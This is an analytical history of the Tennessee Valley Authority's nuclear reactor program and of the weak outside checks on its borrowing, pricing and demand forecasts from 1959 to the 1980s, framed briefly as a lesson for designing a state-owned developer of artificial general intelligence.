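# The Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear program and the weakness of outside checks on a self-financing state enterprise

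## How TVA was governed, financed and supervised

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a corporation owned by the United States government. It generates and sells electricity across about 80,000 square miles of the American South, covering Tennessee and parts of six other states. Between 1966 and the mid-1970s it committed itself to 17 nuclear reactors at seven sites. It later cancelled eight of them and left others unfinished for decades, and in 1985 it shut down all five that it was licensed to run. *Tennessee Valley Authority* (1995), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, found that TVA owed about $26 billion by September 1994. TVA had spent about $25 billion on reactors, but only about $5 billion of that had gone into units that were then running.

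Like TVA, private American utilities overestimated demand and abandoned reactors. TVA was unusual because hardly anyone outside it had the authority to refuse its choice of plants, its prices or its borrowing. It had few outside checks, meaning bodies that reviewed its decisions and that it did not control. How much difference this made is relevant to anyone designing a self-financing state enterprise, including people who want a government to own the developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can do.

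### Three directors

Congress created TVA through the *Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933*. The act's purposes were navigation, flood control, reforestation, farming, industry and national defence. Power was a side business at first, and a later section of the act let the new corporation sell any "surplus power" its dams produced.

The act gave all the corporation's powers to a three-member board. The President appointed the directors with the Senate's consent and named the chairman. Terms lasted nine years, with one expiring every three years. Directors worked full time and could not hold another job or a stake in a private power company. They also had to profess a belief in the "feasibility and wisdom" of the act, which on a plain reading excluded anyone who thought TVA was a mistake.

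The same three people ran TVA and supervised it, with no separate body of part-time directors to question the managers. This design was deliberate. GAO's *Tennessee Valley Authority* (1982) recounts that Congress in 1933 wanted TVA to have the "freedom and elasticity of a private business corporation", and kept control through appointments and annual appropriations. Congress has since amended the act to provide for a nine-member board.

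### From dams to coal

That yearly vote restrained TVA for as long as TVA depended on it. TVA had started its first coal-fired plant in 1941, when the government feared that a dry year would leave war factories short of power (Stafford, 2024, *The Case for Public Nuclear Power*). Kentucky Dam, finished in 1944, brought TVA to the limit of what the river could supply, but households, factories and the government's uranium-enrichment plants needed more power. TVA relied more on coal after the war, and by 1955 it was getting more of its power from coal than from water.

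TVA depended on Congress for the money to build coal plants. *The Great Compromise*, TVA's own history of the period, puts the appropriations of 1950 to 1954 at more than $1 billion, nearly all of it for coal plants. Congress twice refused to fund a plant. In 1948 a Republican majority rejected one at New Johnsonville, Tennessee, which the Democrats funded after winning that autumn's elections. After Dwight Eisenhower became President in 1953, Congress rejected another at Fulton, north of Memphis. Two private power companies then set out to build a plant that would supply Memphis in TVA's place, and gave up only after a conflict of interest came to light. From 1948 TVA also needed Congress to approve any new generating project before spending its own power revenue on it.

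This was plant-by-plant control, but it was a poor way to find out whether the region needed a particular plant, because the dispute was largely about whether the government should be in the power business at all. Eisenhower called TVA "creeping socialism" and told friends he would like to sell it.

### The bargain of 1959

In 1955 TVA asked Congress to let it sell bonds and repay them from its electricity sales. Under this arrangement, called self-financing, TVA would pay for operations and construction from sales and borrowing instead of yearly appropriations. Neighboring private power companies feared that TVA would sell cheap power to their customers once it was free of the appropriations committees, and their allies in the House delayed the bill for years. The bill moved forward after a compromise, backed by the Georgia Power Company, limited the territory where TVA could sell power.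 Eisenhower signed it as *Public Law 86-137* on 6 August 1959.

The law let TVA have up to $750 million of bonds outstanding at any one time and spend the proceeds on building, buying or enlarging power plants and lines. Congress raised this bond ceiling four times in the next twenty years, to $30 billion. TVA could pay bondholders only from the power revenue left after operating costs and payments to states and counties in place of taxes. The United States did not guarantee the bonds, but by 1995 GAO was reporting that the financial community saw an implicit guarantee, believing that the government would prevent a default.

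TVA's board had to set electricity rates high enough to cover operations, debt service, payments to the Treasury and any further margin it thought desirable, while keeping them "as low as are feasible". Nobody outside TVA reviewed the rates. The requirement to cover debt service reassured lenders and made the region's electricity customers responsible for repaying whatever the board chose to borrow. TVA also had to pay the Treasury a yearly return on the money Congress had already put into its power plants, and to repay $1 billion of that money in instalments that began at $10 million a year.

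The same law repealed the 1948 rule on new projects and exempted TVA's bond sales, and its spending of the proceeds, from the limits of any other law. The Secretary of the Treasury could delay a bond issue, but not block it, by objecting to its date or maximum interest rate. TVA could borrow up to $150 million from the Treasury in the meantime, and after eight months without agreement it could sell the bonds anyway.

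Congress wrote in a replacement for the control it was giving up. TVA could not start a new power project until its construction program had been before Congress for ninety days, during which the two houses could change it by a joint vote. If they did nothing, the program counted as approved. This was much weaker than the old rule, under which a project could not go ahead unless Congress acted, but every new plant would still have come before Congress.

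The provision on TVA's budget lasted eight days. Eisenhower objected that it let TVA go over his head to Congress and gave him no say in the budget TVA sent there. To avoid a veto, congressional leaders agreed to remove the provision, and *Public Law 86-157* (1959), which does little else, became law on 14 August. Eisenhower had defended his authority over TVA's budget, but his budget office then made no use of it. In 1982, GAO thought that Congress had left itself no routine say in what TVA built.

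TVA also faced a territorial limit, known as the fence. It could not make itself or its customers a source of power outside the area they had mainly served on 1 July 1957, except within a margin of up to five miles around the edge, totalling no more than 2,000 square miles. The fence protected neighbouring utilities from TVA. It also meant that if TVA built too much capacity, it would have few places to sell the surplus, since outside the permitted area it could only exchange power with utilities with which it already had exchange arrangements in 1957.

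### The distributors

The fence did not stop the neighbours from selling inside TVA's territory. TVA's contracts did most of that work.

TVA sells power wholesale to distributors, mostly city utilities and rural cooperatives, which own the local wires. It sells little directly to households. In testimony published in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Revenue Bond Financing by the TVA* (1966), TVA's chairman, Aubrey Wagner, counted 158 distributors: 106 municipal systems, 50 cooperatives and two small private companies. They served most of the region's 1.9 million electricity customers. TVA also directly supplied 35 large industrial firms and ten federal establishments.

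The 1933 act allowed contracts of up to twenty years. A distributor typically agreed to buy all its power from TVA, an arrangement lawyers call an all-requirements contract. The Pennyrile cooperative in Kentucky, for example, stated in its contract that it wished to continue buying its "entire power requirements" from TVA. TVA was still signing new contracts of this kind in 2019 (Neuburger 2024). By 1995 nearly every distributor had to give ten years' notice before it could leave. Even then, it would have needed TVA's transmission lines to bring in power from elsewhere, and no law required TVA to carry that power.

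TVA also controlled retail prices. Its board approved what distributors charged their customers, and when TVA raised its charges in July 1977 and July 1978, it raised the wholesale and resale schedules together. A dissatisfied household could complain to its city council, but the council could not turn to another supplier or set rates without TVA's approval.

### Who could refuse

A binding check is an outside check that can refuse, halt or reverse a decision. The clearest example at TVA was the nuclear licensing authority, whose permission TVA needed to build or run a reactor. An advisory check can investigate and report but cannot compel a change. GAO had been an advisory check on TVA since 1941. The 1933 act required GAO to audit TVA at least once a year, and GAO interpreted this as leaving it the power to disallow improper spending, as it could at most federal agencies. TVA disagreed,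 and the two asked Congress to settle the matter. Congress sided with TVA on the ground that such a power would hamper a business, which made GAO's rulings on TVA's spending advisory.

The President could choose TVA's directors and dismiss them. Franklin Roosevelt removed the first chairman in 1938 for refusing to document his charges against his colleagues, and a federal appeals court upheld the removal. As of 1982, no other director had been dismissed. A President who disliked the reactor program could in theory have dismissed the board and appointed a new one. Waiting for terms to expire would have taken about three years to change one seat and six to change a majority.

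The Senate could reject nominees for TVA director, but directors had no further obligations to it once confirmed. GAO found that the Senate had failed to approve three nominees in 49 years, in 1951, 1975 and 1976, and noted that appointments had caused much less controversy than TVA's activities.

Congress as a whole could amend the act, remove a director by a vote of both houses, hold hearings, or decline to raise the bond ceiling. Only the ceiling forced Congress to make a decision, because TVA had to return every four to seven years, when it ran out of room to borrow. The ceiling did limit borrowing, but it applied to TVA's total debt rather than to individual plants. Supporters also presented each increase as costing the public nothing. Johnson (1966), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Increasing the Limitation on TVA Revenue Bonds*, told his guests that the new plants would not take a cent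 of taxpayers' money.

The President's budget office received TVA's power budget every year but, according to GAO, had not modified it since 1959. GAO's explanation was not entirely consistent. Its report says in one place that the office had authority to change the figures, but elsewhere cites a "lack of explicit approval authority", a shortage of staff, and TVA's view that the office had no proper role in the matter. In practice, the budget went to the office and to Congress mainly for information.

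Although TVA was a federal body, it needed licenses for its reactors, from the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975 and from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) after that. The licensing authority was the only outside body that dealt with individual reactors and could stop them, but it regulated safety and had no power over TVA's prices or borrowing. In the early years, the Atomic Energy Commission was also a TVA customer. Two of its plants bought TVA's power, and a Tennessee senator told the 1966 hearing that its works at Oak Ridge had at one time taken 55 percent of TVA's output.

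The courts refused to review TVA's rates, which they held were for the board to decide. They would hear a neighbouring utility's claim that TVA had expanded beyond its legal territory, but this right gave utilities limited protection. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hardin v. Kentucky Utilities Co* (1968), a private company tried to stop TVA from supplying two Tennessee villages where the company had sold 94 percent of the power. A winter month's electricity for an electrically heated house cost $75.53 from the company and might cost $30.50 with TVA power. The justices agreed that the company could sue, since Congress had limited TVA's territory to protect firms like it. But they also ruled that the board's own view of where its territory lay should stand unless it lacked reasonable support, and TVA won.

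The ratepayers who financed TVA had no formal power over it. They did not elect its board, which did not open its meetings to the public until 1975.

Some outsiders could judge whether a reactor was safe, and Congress could judge whether TVA's total debt was too high. But no one outside TVA was responsible for deciding whether a given plant was needed and worth its price, or for rejecting it if it was not. When TVA ordered its first two reactors from General Electric in June 1966, its board needed no outside consent to sign the contract.

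### What a private utility faced

Most Americans bought their electricity from private, investor-owned utilities. Like TVA, each of these companies had a monopoly in its area, and in exchange a state utility commission approved its prices and often its investments. GAO compared TVA with these utilities in 1982.

If a commission found in a prudence review that poor management had caused a cost, it could refuse to let the company recover that cost from its customers, which was called a disallowance. Shareholders then bore the loss through lower profits, and they could vote the directors out. A federal commission reviewed wholesale prices, and the company could be sued over them. Many states had begun to make their own forecasts of demand to test the company's, and members of the public could dispute the figures at hearings on new plants before a decision.

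Rating agencies also examined a utility's building plans and finances, and a bad rating raised the interest it paid lenders. The agencies gave TVA's bonds their highest ratings in the 1960s. But from 1974 TVA sold all its bonds to the Federal Financing Bank, a government body that did not examine TVA's finances before buying them.

The contrast between TVA and private utilities was probably less sharp in 1966 than in 1982, the year GAO described, because the industry's troubles had made commissions more watchful in the intervening years. GAO also warned that private utilities faced rising prices and heavy construction too, and that it would be misleading to blame these solely on TVA's independence. Still, a private company that built the wrong plant could lose its shareholders' money. TVA had no shareholders, so its costs fell on its customers or stayed in its debt.

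### Why a reactor commits its owner early

In a power reactor, uranium atoms split inside the fuel and give off heat, which boils water into steam. The steam turns a turbine connected to a generator, much as in a plant that burns coal. A reactor with its turbine and generator is called a unit. Each of TVA's first nuclear units was to produce about 1,100 megawatts (millions of watts), at a time when TVA's whole system had a capacity of 17,100 megawatts. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output over a period as a share of the most it could have produced.

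The owner of a nuclear plant pays most of its cost before there is any electricity to sell. The study that TVA gave the Senate Committee on Public Works in 1966 put the cost of the first two reactors at $116 per kilowatt of capacity, or about $247 million for the pair. TVA also had to pay about $33 million per reactor for the first load of fuel before delivery. Construction would take four to five years. TVA then planned to recover the cost of the plant over 35 years, with interest at 4.5 percent. Its comparison with coal assumed a capacity factor of 85 percent for the nuclear plant.

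On those figures, each kilowatt-hour would cost 2.37 mills (tenths of a cent) at the plant, of which fuel accounted for 1.25 and the plant itself for only 0.89. But construction costs grew out of control. By 1995 GAO expected a single reactor, Watts Bar 1, to cost $6.8 billion after 22 years of building. At that price, most of what customers pay for is money spent before the reactor delivers any electricity, including the interest that builds up during construction. The owner of an unneeded coal plant can shut it down and stop buying coal, but idling an unneeded reactor saves little, and a half-built one has no income to set against its debt.

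An oversight body that reviews a reactor after it is finished can still decide who pays for it, but to prevent the spending it must act before or during construction.

The table lists the start dates and cancellations that GAO recorded for the 17 units, along with their later outcomes. Stafford notes that TVA eventually completed seven reactors at three sites.

| Site | Units | Construction began | Fate |
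|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, Alabama | 1, 2, 3 | 1967, 1967, 1968 | In service 1974, 1975 and 1977; shut down 1985; later restarted |
| Sequoyah, Tennessee | 1, 2 | 1970 | In service 1981 and 1982; shut down 1985; later restarted |
| Watts Bar, Tennessee | 1, 2 | 1973 | In service 1996 and 2016 |
| Bellefonte, Alabama | 1, 2 | 1974 | Never finished |
| Hartsville, Tennessee | A1, A2 | 1976 | Cancelled 1984 |
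| Hartsville, Tennessee | B1, B2 | 1977 | Cancelled 1982 |
| Phipps Bend, Tennessee | 1, 2 | 1977 | Cancelled 1982 |
| Yellow Creek, Mississippi | 1, 2 | 1978 | Cancelled 1984 |

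## Forecasting how much electricity the region would need

A utility must order a reactor ten years before it needs the power, so it has to forecast how much electricity its customers will want by then. TVA did not need outside approval for its forecasts. In July 1977 it expected the region's electricity use to grow by 5.4 percent a year until 1990. Three years later its medium estimate for the 1980s was 2.45 percent a year, but by then it had started building all 17 reactors.

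### From a forecast to a number of reactors

Forecasters predict both energy, the kilowatt-hours customers use over a year, and peak demand, the most megawatts they draw at any one moment. A utility sizes its system for the peak because it can store very little electricity. It also needs spare plants to cover repairs, breakdowns and unusual weather. The reserve margin is this spare capacity as a percentage of peak demand.

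In November 1978 GAO, headed by Elmer Staats, published its first major review of TVA's power program since 1959. *Electric Energy Options Hold Great Promise for the Tennessee Valley Authority* (Staats, 1978) used a reserve margin of 22 percent, which TVA had suggested. TVA had forecast in 1977 that demand would peak at 34,300 megawatts in 1985. With that margin, it would need about 41,800 megawatts of capacity, 16,700 more than the 25,100 it had in 1975. The 17 reactors were to supply 20,245 megawatts, an average of about 1,190 each, so 14 reactors of that size would cover the shortfall.

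In 1966 TVA expected a reactor to take four or five years to build. By 1980 its chairman, S. David Freeman, was telling senators that the decision to build had to come 10 to 20 years before the power was needed (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Power Program of the Tennessee Valley Authority*, 1981). With lead times that long, a utility has to commit to a plant before it can know whether its forecast is right.

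### What compounding does over fifteen years

The table shows what different growth rates would have meant for TVA by 1990. It starts from the 1975 peak of 18,600 megawatts and assumes that the peak grows as fast as yearly use, the margin stays at 22 percent, and each reactor adds 1,190 megawatts.

| Growth per year | Demand after 15 years | Peak in 1990 (megawatts) | Capacity needed (megawatts) | Extra reactors compared with 2 percent growth |
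|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | 3.17 times | 59,000 | 72,000 | 35 |
| 5.4 percent | 2.20 times | 40,900 | 49,900 | 16 |
| 4.5 percent | 1.94 times | 36,000 | 43,900 | 11 |
| 2 percent | 1.35 times | 25,000 | 30,500 | none |

Excluding the government's uranium-enrichment plants, electricity use by TVA's customers grew 8.2 percent a year between 1960 and 1970, and 2.1 percent a year between 1973 and 1979. The two middle rows come from the July 1977 forecast. GAO's *Electric Energy Options for the Tennessee Valley Authority* (1979), a summary of testimony to Congress, gives 4.5 percent as the forecast for a 15-year period. The full 1978 review shows that 4.5 percent was the average for 1975 to 2000, and that TVA expected 5.4 percent for the years to 1990, when the reactors were due.

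If demand grew 5.4 percent a year instead of 2 percent, the region would need 16 more reactors by 1990, almost the whole program. In the first year, the difference would be only about 630 megawatts, or half a reactor's output, which a mild winter or a recession could easily hide. By the time the error was obvious, TVA would have spent years building for the higher growth rate.

### How TVA made its forecast

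TVA prepared one official forecast a year by estimating demand separately for households, businesses that distributors served, large firms that TVA served directly, and federal agencies, then adding up the results. TVA's forecasting staff later described the 1977 forecast as mainly a combination of trends and extrapolations, adjusted by judgement. They also had econometric models, which use past data to estimate how electricity use responds to factors such as prices and incomes.

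Freeman recalled that when earlier boards planned the nuclear program, demand looked likely to double every ten years. Demand had grown 8 percent a year in the 1960s, but TVA told the Senate that its forecasts during the 1970s had been lower, ranging from 4.5 to 6.5 percent a year.

One of TVA's own checks showed that a single year of data could greatly change a forecast based on past trends. When its staff extended the trend in household use from 1965–73, they got 80 billion kilowatt-hours for 1986. Adding 1974, a recession year, cut the forecast by a quarter, to 60 billion. TVA's three main methods for forecasting household use gave between 53 and 55 billion for 1986, and it took their closeness as a sign that the figure was reasonable. But the methods shared many assumptions about the future, so they could agree and still be wrong.

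TVA used several methods to forecast electricity sales to shops, offices and smaller factories, including what it called a crude linkage method. It assumed that the region's economy would grow 1.5 times as fast as the nation's, and that sales to these customers would grow 1.3 times as fast as the region's economy. Sales would therefore grow 1.95 times as fast as the national economy, or 8.2 percent a year with national growth of 4.2 percent. TVA settled on a forecast of about 7 percent a year to 1990, although these customers' use had grown by 6.3 percent a year from 1965 to 1975.

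TVA knew little about these customers. It had not classified the businesses that accounted for about a third of the group's demand. TVA forecast that these businesses would use more than 26 billion kilowatt-hours in 1990, more than all the large industries it served directly had used in 1976. It relied on 1970 census data for what equipment households owned, and used figures for Tennessee instead of its whole territory. Staats also found no recent detailed analysis behind the forecast for most of the large industrial customers, apart from a study of the aluminium industry.

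TVA also expected each household's miscellaneous electricity use to rise from 335 kilowatt-hours in 1976 to 1,750 in 1986. GAO thought TVA based this increase on trends in small appliances and an assumption that people in the region would start driving electric cars. Without the increase, TVA's household forecast would have nearly matched the higher of GAO's two alternatives.

### Price, and the price of the reactors

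Customers use less electricity when it costs more. Economists measure this response as price elasticity, the percentage change in use that follows a 1 percent change in price. TVA estimated an elasticity of -0.6 for households, meaning that a 1 percent price rise would eventually reduce their use by 0.6 percent. GAO's household model used -1.0, and estimates from other studies of the region were between these two figures.

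The 1977 forecast allowed for customers' delayed response to earlier price rises. But it assumed that the real, inflation-adjusted price would stay roughly constant from 1975 to 1990, because large reactors would be cheap to run. TVA's real wholesale price rose by 39 percent between 1975 and 1980. If a rise of that size reached customers in full, they would eventually use about 18 percent less electricity at a price elasticity of -0.6, or 28 percent less at -1.0, other things being equal. This made the price assumption one of the most important numbers in the forecast. Commenting on GAO's draft in July 1978, the Department of Energy warned that the assumption seemed to rest on information from 1976 or earlier.

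The reactors also raised the price of electricity, because customers paid the interest on TVA's borrowing. Higher bills led customers to use less, which left fewer kilowatt-hours to cover TVA's fixed costs and raised the price per kilowatt-hour again. A forecast that holds the price steady leaves out this effect, so it can show a need for plants that customers will not want to pay for.

National Economic Research Associates, a consulting firm, told TVA in November 1978 that "closing this loop" was essential. In 1980 TVA said it was doing so by comparing the electricity price assumed in its forecast with the price its building plans implied, and revising the forecast if the two differed. The reactors had caused only a minority of the price rise by then. TVA attributed 39 percent of the increase since 1966 to coal and 23 percent to interest, and the nuclear program accounted for over half of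 the interest share. But most of the borrowing for the reactors was still to come.

### A slower region and an uncertain customer

TVA had also assumed that the region would keep growing faster than the country. From 1970 to 1973 the region's output grew by 7.1 percent a year, against 4.7 percent nationally. From 1973 to 1979 it grew by 2.0 percent a year, against 2.5 percent nationally. Manufacturing employment had risen by 4.4 percent a year in the 1960s but now barely rose. Freeman said the recession after the 1973 oil embargo hit the region harder because its industries used so much energy.

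TVA's forecasts took years to reflect the change. Peach (1980), testifying as head of GAO's energy division, told the Senate that until its August 1980 forecast, TVA had assumed that the old relationship with national growth would return. It was hard to know in 1977 whether the slowdown was permanent, and TVA was still studying the cause in 1980. That uncertainty was a good reason to test a plan against slow growth, which TVA could not do with a single forecast.

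Another large uncertainty was demand from the federal plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Paducah, Kentucky, which enriched uranium for reactors and weapons. The plants used about a fifth of TVA's output, and their demand had misled forecasters before. In the 1960s, falling federal purchases held growth in TVA's total load to 4.1 percent a year, half the rate for its other customers.

The Department of Energy had contracted for 4,485 megawatts from 1985, and both TVA and GAO used that figure in their projections. But the contract reserved capacity without guaranteeing that the department would use it. By 1980 TVA expected the department's plants to need only 2,314 megawatts in 1985, a reduction of almost two reactors' capacity. A few decisions made outside TVA could add or remove a great deal of demand, as they can now for utilities planning for data centers.

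The enrichment plants were a particularly risky reason to build reactors, because much of their work was making fuel for reactors. If utilities elsewhere overestimated demand and then cancelled their nuclear plants, the enrichment plants would need less power, and TVA could lose part of its largest customer's business just when its other sales were disappointing. Newer enrichment methods, such as the gas centrifuge, also reportedly needed only a tenth as much electricity.

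### GAO's alternatives and the falling forecasts

Staats urged TVA to abandon its "single, unreviewed forecast", survey its customers and prepare several projections covering 25 years. GAO made two projections of its own, in which demand grew by 4.0 percent and 2.7 percent a year from 1975 to 2000. Under the lower projection, peak demand in 2000 would be 37,100 megawatts, while TVA had forecast 62,600.

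The Department of Energy objected that a utility has to plan for a particular level of demand, so it must pick its best estimate and revise it. That is true of the final decision, but a range of estimates would still have shown the board how much money it was risking on one of them. Freeman, who had recently become TVA's chairman, replied that almost everything GAO criticised was already obsolete. He was partly right, since TVA was preparing several forecasts by then.

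A more serious weakness of GAO's review was that it treated the seven nuclear plants already under way as settled and concentrated on whether TVA should build anything after them. Under the review's own lower projection, TVA would need 35,900 megawatts of capacity in 1985, but it planned to have 43,700. The difference equaled the capacity of six or seven reactors, yet GAO did not advise TVA to reconsider any of the 17. The review also came out the same year construction began at Yellow Creek, the last site.

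TVA's forecasts then fell every year. TVA prepared its "1981" forecast in August 1980, so the year in a forecast's name can differ from the year TVA made it. Peach listed the cases TVA considered for each forecast.

| Forecast | Lowest case | Middle case | Highest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1977 | none | 5.4 percent | none |
| 1978 | 3.2 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent |
| 1979 | 2.4 percent | 3.6 percent | 4.6 percent |
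| 1980 | 2.3 percent | 3.3 percent | 4.5 percent |
| 1981 | 1.4 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent |

The figures are yearly growth in electricity use up to 1990, starting from 1976 in the first row, 1978 in the next two and 1980 in the last two.

TVA's forecasting method had improved greatly. The agency now had five models and data from a survey of 9,400 households. It varied five factors: economic growth, the price of electricity, the price of competing fuels, its conservation programs and the enrichment load. Each of the first four could be low, medium or high, and the enrichment load could take two values, which made 162 possible combinations. TVA chose three of them as its low, medium and high planning cases.

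By early 1980, demand was already far below the 1977 forecast. If sales had grown steadily as forecast, they would have reached about 137 billion kilowatt-hours that year, but TVA expected to sell 117.9 billion. The gap was roughly what two or three reactors produce in a year, although part of it came from the enrichment plants.

The expected peaks fell even further. In 1977 TVA had forecast a peak of 46,700 megawatts in 1992. Its medium case of August 1980 implied about 28,300, a drop equal to the output of 15 reactors. GAO's forecasts had also been too high. Even its lower projection for 1992, 33,600 megawatts, was above TVA's new high case. GAO's review was less independent than it looked, because it had borrowed many of TVA's inputs, including the enrichment contract and the assumption that the region's output would grow 5.8 percent a year until 1985.

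### How large a surplus

In December 1980 Peach compared the new forecasts with TVA's construction schedule, which still included all the unfinished reactors, though TVA had delayed four by then. In the low case, TVA would have about six more reactors than it needed to meet the summer peak by the early to mid-1990s. In the medium case, the summer surplus would be 2,969 megawatts in 1990, the capacity of between two and three reactors. In the high case, there would be little or no surplus.

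These figures counted only the capacity left over after TVA's desired reserve, and that reserve had grown. In 1979 TVA had adopted a standard under which it would cut off customers with guaranteed supply for no more than 168 hours a year. This required reserve margins of roughly 30 to 40 percent during the 1980s, compared with 22 percent in GAO's earlier review. Peach told the Senate Appropriations Committee that utilities generally planned for 15 to 25 percent. He understood that TVA tended to treat its system as closed, while many other utilities counted on help from their neighbours in an emergency.

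The choice of margin greatly affected the surplus, and a check of the demand forecast alone would have missed this effect. With a 25 percent margin, the medium-case surplus in 1990 would have been about 5,400 megawatts instead of 2,969, a difference equal to two reactors. TVA had a cost-benefit study to support its standard, but as Peach pointed out, building had since become more expensive, which weakened the case for so much spare capacity.

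### Telling a forecast from a justification

TVA's record does not suggest that its staff simply invented the demand that the reactors required. In the crude linkage method, they used a multiplier of 1.3 where past data suggested 1.6, which lowered the result. But for large industrial customers, they chose a 1990 estimate of 43 billion kilowatt-hours, based on a survey of firms and past trends, over a model's estimate of 39.3 billion, reasoning that the model could not predict which industries might move to the region.

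A reviewer can learn more from a series of forecasts than from a single one. Forecasters who use all the information they have should revise up about as often as down. All four of TVA's revisions after 1977 lowered the middle estimate, so by 1980 there was reason to expect the next forecast to be lower too. The pattern does not prove bad faith, since other utilities were also cutting their forecasts.

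TVA at first changed its construction plan as its forecasts changed. The board delayed four reactors in May 1979 and delayed them further a year later. The August 1980 forecast was lower still, but this time the board decided to build for the high case, in which demand grew by 3.26 percent a year to 1990. That was almost the same as the 3.33 percent in the medium case four months earlier. Choosing the high case meant the board could keep a schedule that the earlier medium case would have supported about equally well.

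Freeman had a serious argument for building more than the middle forecast required. TVA put the chance that demand in 1990 would exceed the high case at slightly under 10 percent, but he thought a shortage would do more harm than a surplus. He estimated that overbuilding would add about 7 percent to rates in 1990, while underbuilding would add about 10 percent by the late 1990s and lose the region jobs. Building extra capacity can be reasonable if shortages do much more harm than surpluses, but that is a judgement about risk, and a reviewer should examine it separately from the forecast. The 7 percent estimate, for instance, assumed that TVA would finish the reactors on schedule.

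His other argument, which was harder to test, was that earlier boards had believed plentiful power would attract industry and so create its own demand. Freeman made a similar case himself, warning that a plan for slow growth would be "a self-fulfilling prophecy". The region's growth in the 1950s and 1960s gave the idea some support, but power was getting cheaper then, and the reactors were now helping to raise its price. The argument could also justify almost any number of plants, because under it, low demand is a reason to build more.

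Before construction starts, a reviewer should ask what level of demand would lead the utility to cancel. Freeman's prepared statement in December 1980 gave no such figure. He said the board would re-examine its decision if the facts changed substantially.

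## Ordering seventeen reactors with almost no operating experience

TVA's board ordered 17 reactors in six rounds between June 1966 and August 1974. The first, Browns Ferry 1, entered commercial service on 1 August 1974, and the board ordered the last four that same month.

### Six rounds of orders

The table follows the American Nuclear Society's *TVA Prepares to Write Final Nuclear Chapters*, a history that Will Davis compiled largely from TVA brochures, government reports and trade journals of the period. TVA bought two types of reactor. In a boiling water reactor, water boils inside the reactor and the steam goes straight to the turbine. In a pressurized water reactor, high pressure keeps the reactor's water liquid, and this hot water boils other water in a separate vessel called a steam generator.

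| Ordered | Plant | Reactors | Supplier and type | Megawatts each | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1966 | Browns Ferry 1, 2 | 2 | General Electric, boiling water | 1,065 | 2 |
| June 1967 | Browns Ferry 3 | 1 | General Electric, boiling water | 1,065 | 3 |
| April 1968 | Sequoyah | 2 | Westinghouse, pressurized water | 1,124 | 5 |
| August 1970 | Watts Bar | 2 | Westinghouse, pressurized water | 1,169 | 7 |
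| August 1970 | Bellefonte | 2 | Babcock & Wilcox, pressurized water | 1,175 | 9 |
| December 1972 | Hartsville | 4 | General Electric, newer boiling water model | about 1,285 | 13 |
| August 1974 | Phipps Bend | 2 | General Electric, newer boiling water model | about 1,300 | 15 |
| August 1974 | Yellow Creek | 2 | Combustion Engineering, pressurized water | about 1,300 | 17 |

In June 1966 TVA told the Senate Committee on Public Works that it would need about 1,500 megawatts of new capacity a year after 1971, that it would compare coal and nuclear power for each addition, and that it did not expect all its future capacity to be of one type. Several later accounts, including GAO's 1995 report, therefore wrongly date the plan for all seventeen reactors to 1966. Stafford's date of 1965 for the announcement of the first plant also seems too early, because by October of that year TVA had only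 finished a feasibility study and decided to invite bids. It awarded the contract on 17 June 1966.

Four years later TVA was still building coal plants. Wagner, still its chairman, listed the projects under construction when he testified in June 1970 (House Committee on Public Works, *TVA Act Amendment*, 1970). They included five reactors and two coal-fired units of 1,300 megawatts each at Cumberland, Tennessee. TVA had just opened bids for two more reactors, with options on another two, and Wagner said it would compare them with coal before choosing. The President's budget office reported at the same hearing that TVA's plans for later plants were now "almost entirely" nuclear. TVA therefore went from a first nuclear plant to a nuclear program between 1966 and 1970, and the total reached 17 only in 1974.

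TVA ordered the reactors in six rounds, so outsiders had six chances to object. A single decision in 1966 would have given them only one, before anyone knew how the first reactor would turn out. TVA later cancelled all eight reactors ordered in the last two rounds.

Prices rose between the rounds of orders. TVA had expected to pay $116 per kilowatt for the first two reactors. By 1970 Wagner was estimating more than $140 per kilowatt for all the capacity then under construction, and "substantially higher" costs for future plants. Even at $140 per kilowatt, the four Hartsville reactors would have cost about $720 million, nearly as much as Congress in 1959 had allowed TVA to borrow for its whole power system.

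### Why Wagner and his staff chose reactors

For the 1966 order, TVA's staff compared two nuclear bids with a coal plant at Cumberland City, northwest of Nashville. Costs per kilowatt-hour are in mills, or tenths of a cent.

| | General Electric reactors | Westinghouse reactors | Coal plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost per kilowatt | $116.0 | $121.2 | $117.0 |
| Construction cost per kilowatt-hour | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
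| Fuel per kilowatt-hour | 1.25 | 1.39 | 1.69 |
| Total per kilowatt-hour, with transmission | 2.39 | 2.56 | 2.90 |

TVA expected the reactors to cost about as much to build as the coal plant, so nearly all the saving would come from cheaper fuel. General Electric's reactors would save 0.51 mills per kilowatt-hour, or $8.1 million a year.

On these figures, the reactors' expected saving over coal equalled 57 percent of their construction charge, so a construction overrun of that size would have erased it if the coal plant had stayed on budget. The saving could also have disappeared if the reactors had run less than planned, because the construction cost would have been spread over fewer kilowatt-hours. TVA assumed that both plants would run at 85 percent of capacity. If the coal plant had done so, the reactors would have lost their advantage at about 54 percent.

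The margin probably looked comfortable in 1966. General Electric had quoted a firm price for equipment that made up about two-thirds of the direct construction cost. It also guaranteed the cost of the reactors' heat until 1982 and agreed to charge only for capacity the reactors achieved.

Stephen Dunn, president of the National Coal Association, objected that much of the saving existed only because TVA paid no federal income tax and could borrow cheaply. He attributed about $3 million of the $8 million annual saving to the cost of financing the fuel, which still left about $5 million a year. His objection applied mainly to the fuel because the two plants cost about the same to build, so cheap borrowing helped both about equally with construction.

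Coal also caused pollution. Wagner told the House committee in 1970 that TVA was installing equipment to remove 99 percent of the fly ash from its chimneys, but that some earlier equipment had performed poorly and nobody yet had a solution for sulfur dioxide. TVA was burning about 25 million tons of coal a year, some of it from strip mines, and at the 1966 hearing a Kentucky senator compared one of the counties that supplied it to the surface of the moon. Reactors avoided the smoke and the coal mining, but they warmed the river, and TVA had to add a 3,000-foot complex of cooling towers at Browns Ferry to meet new temperature limits.

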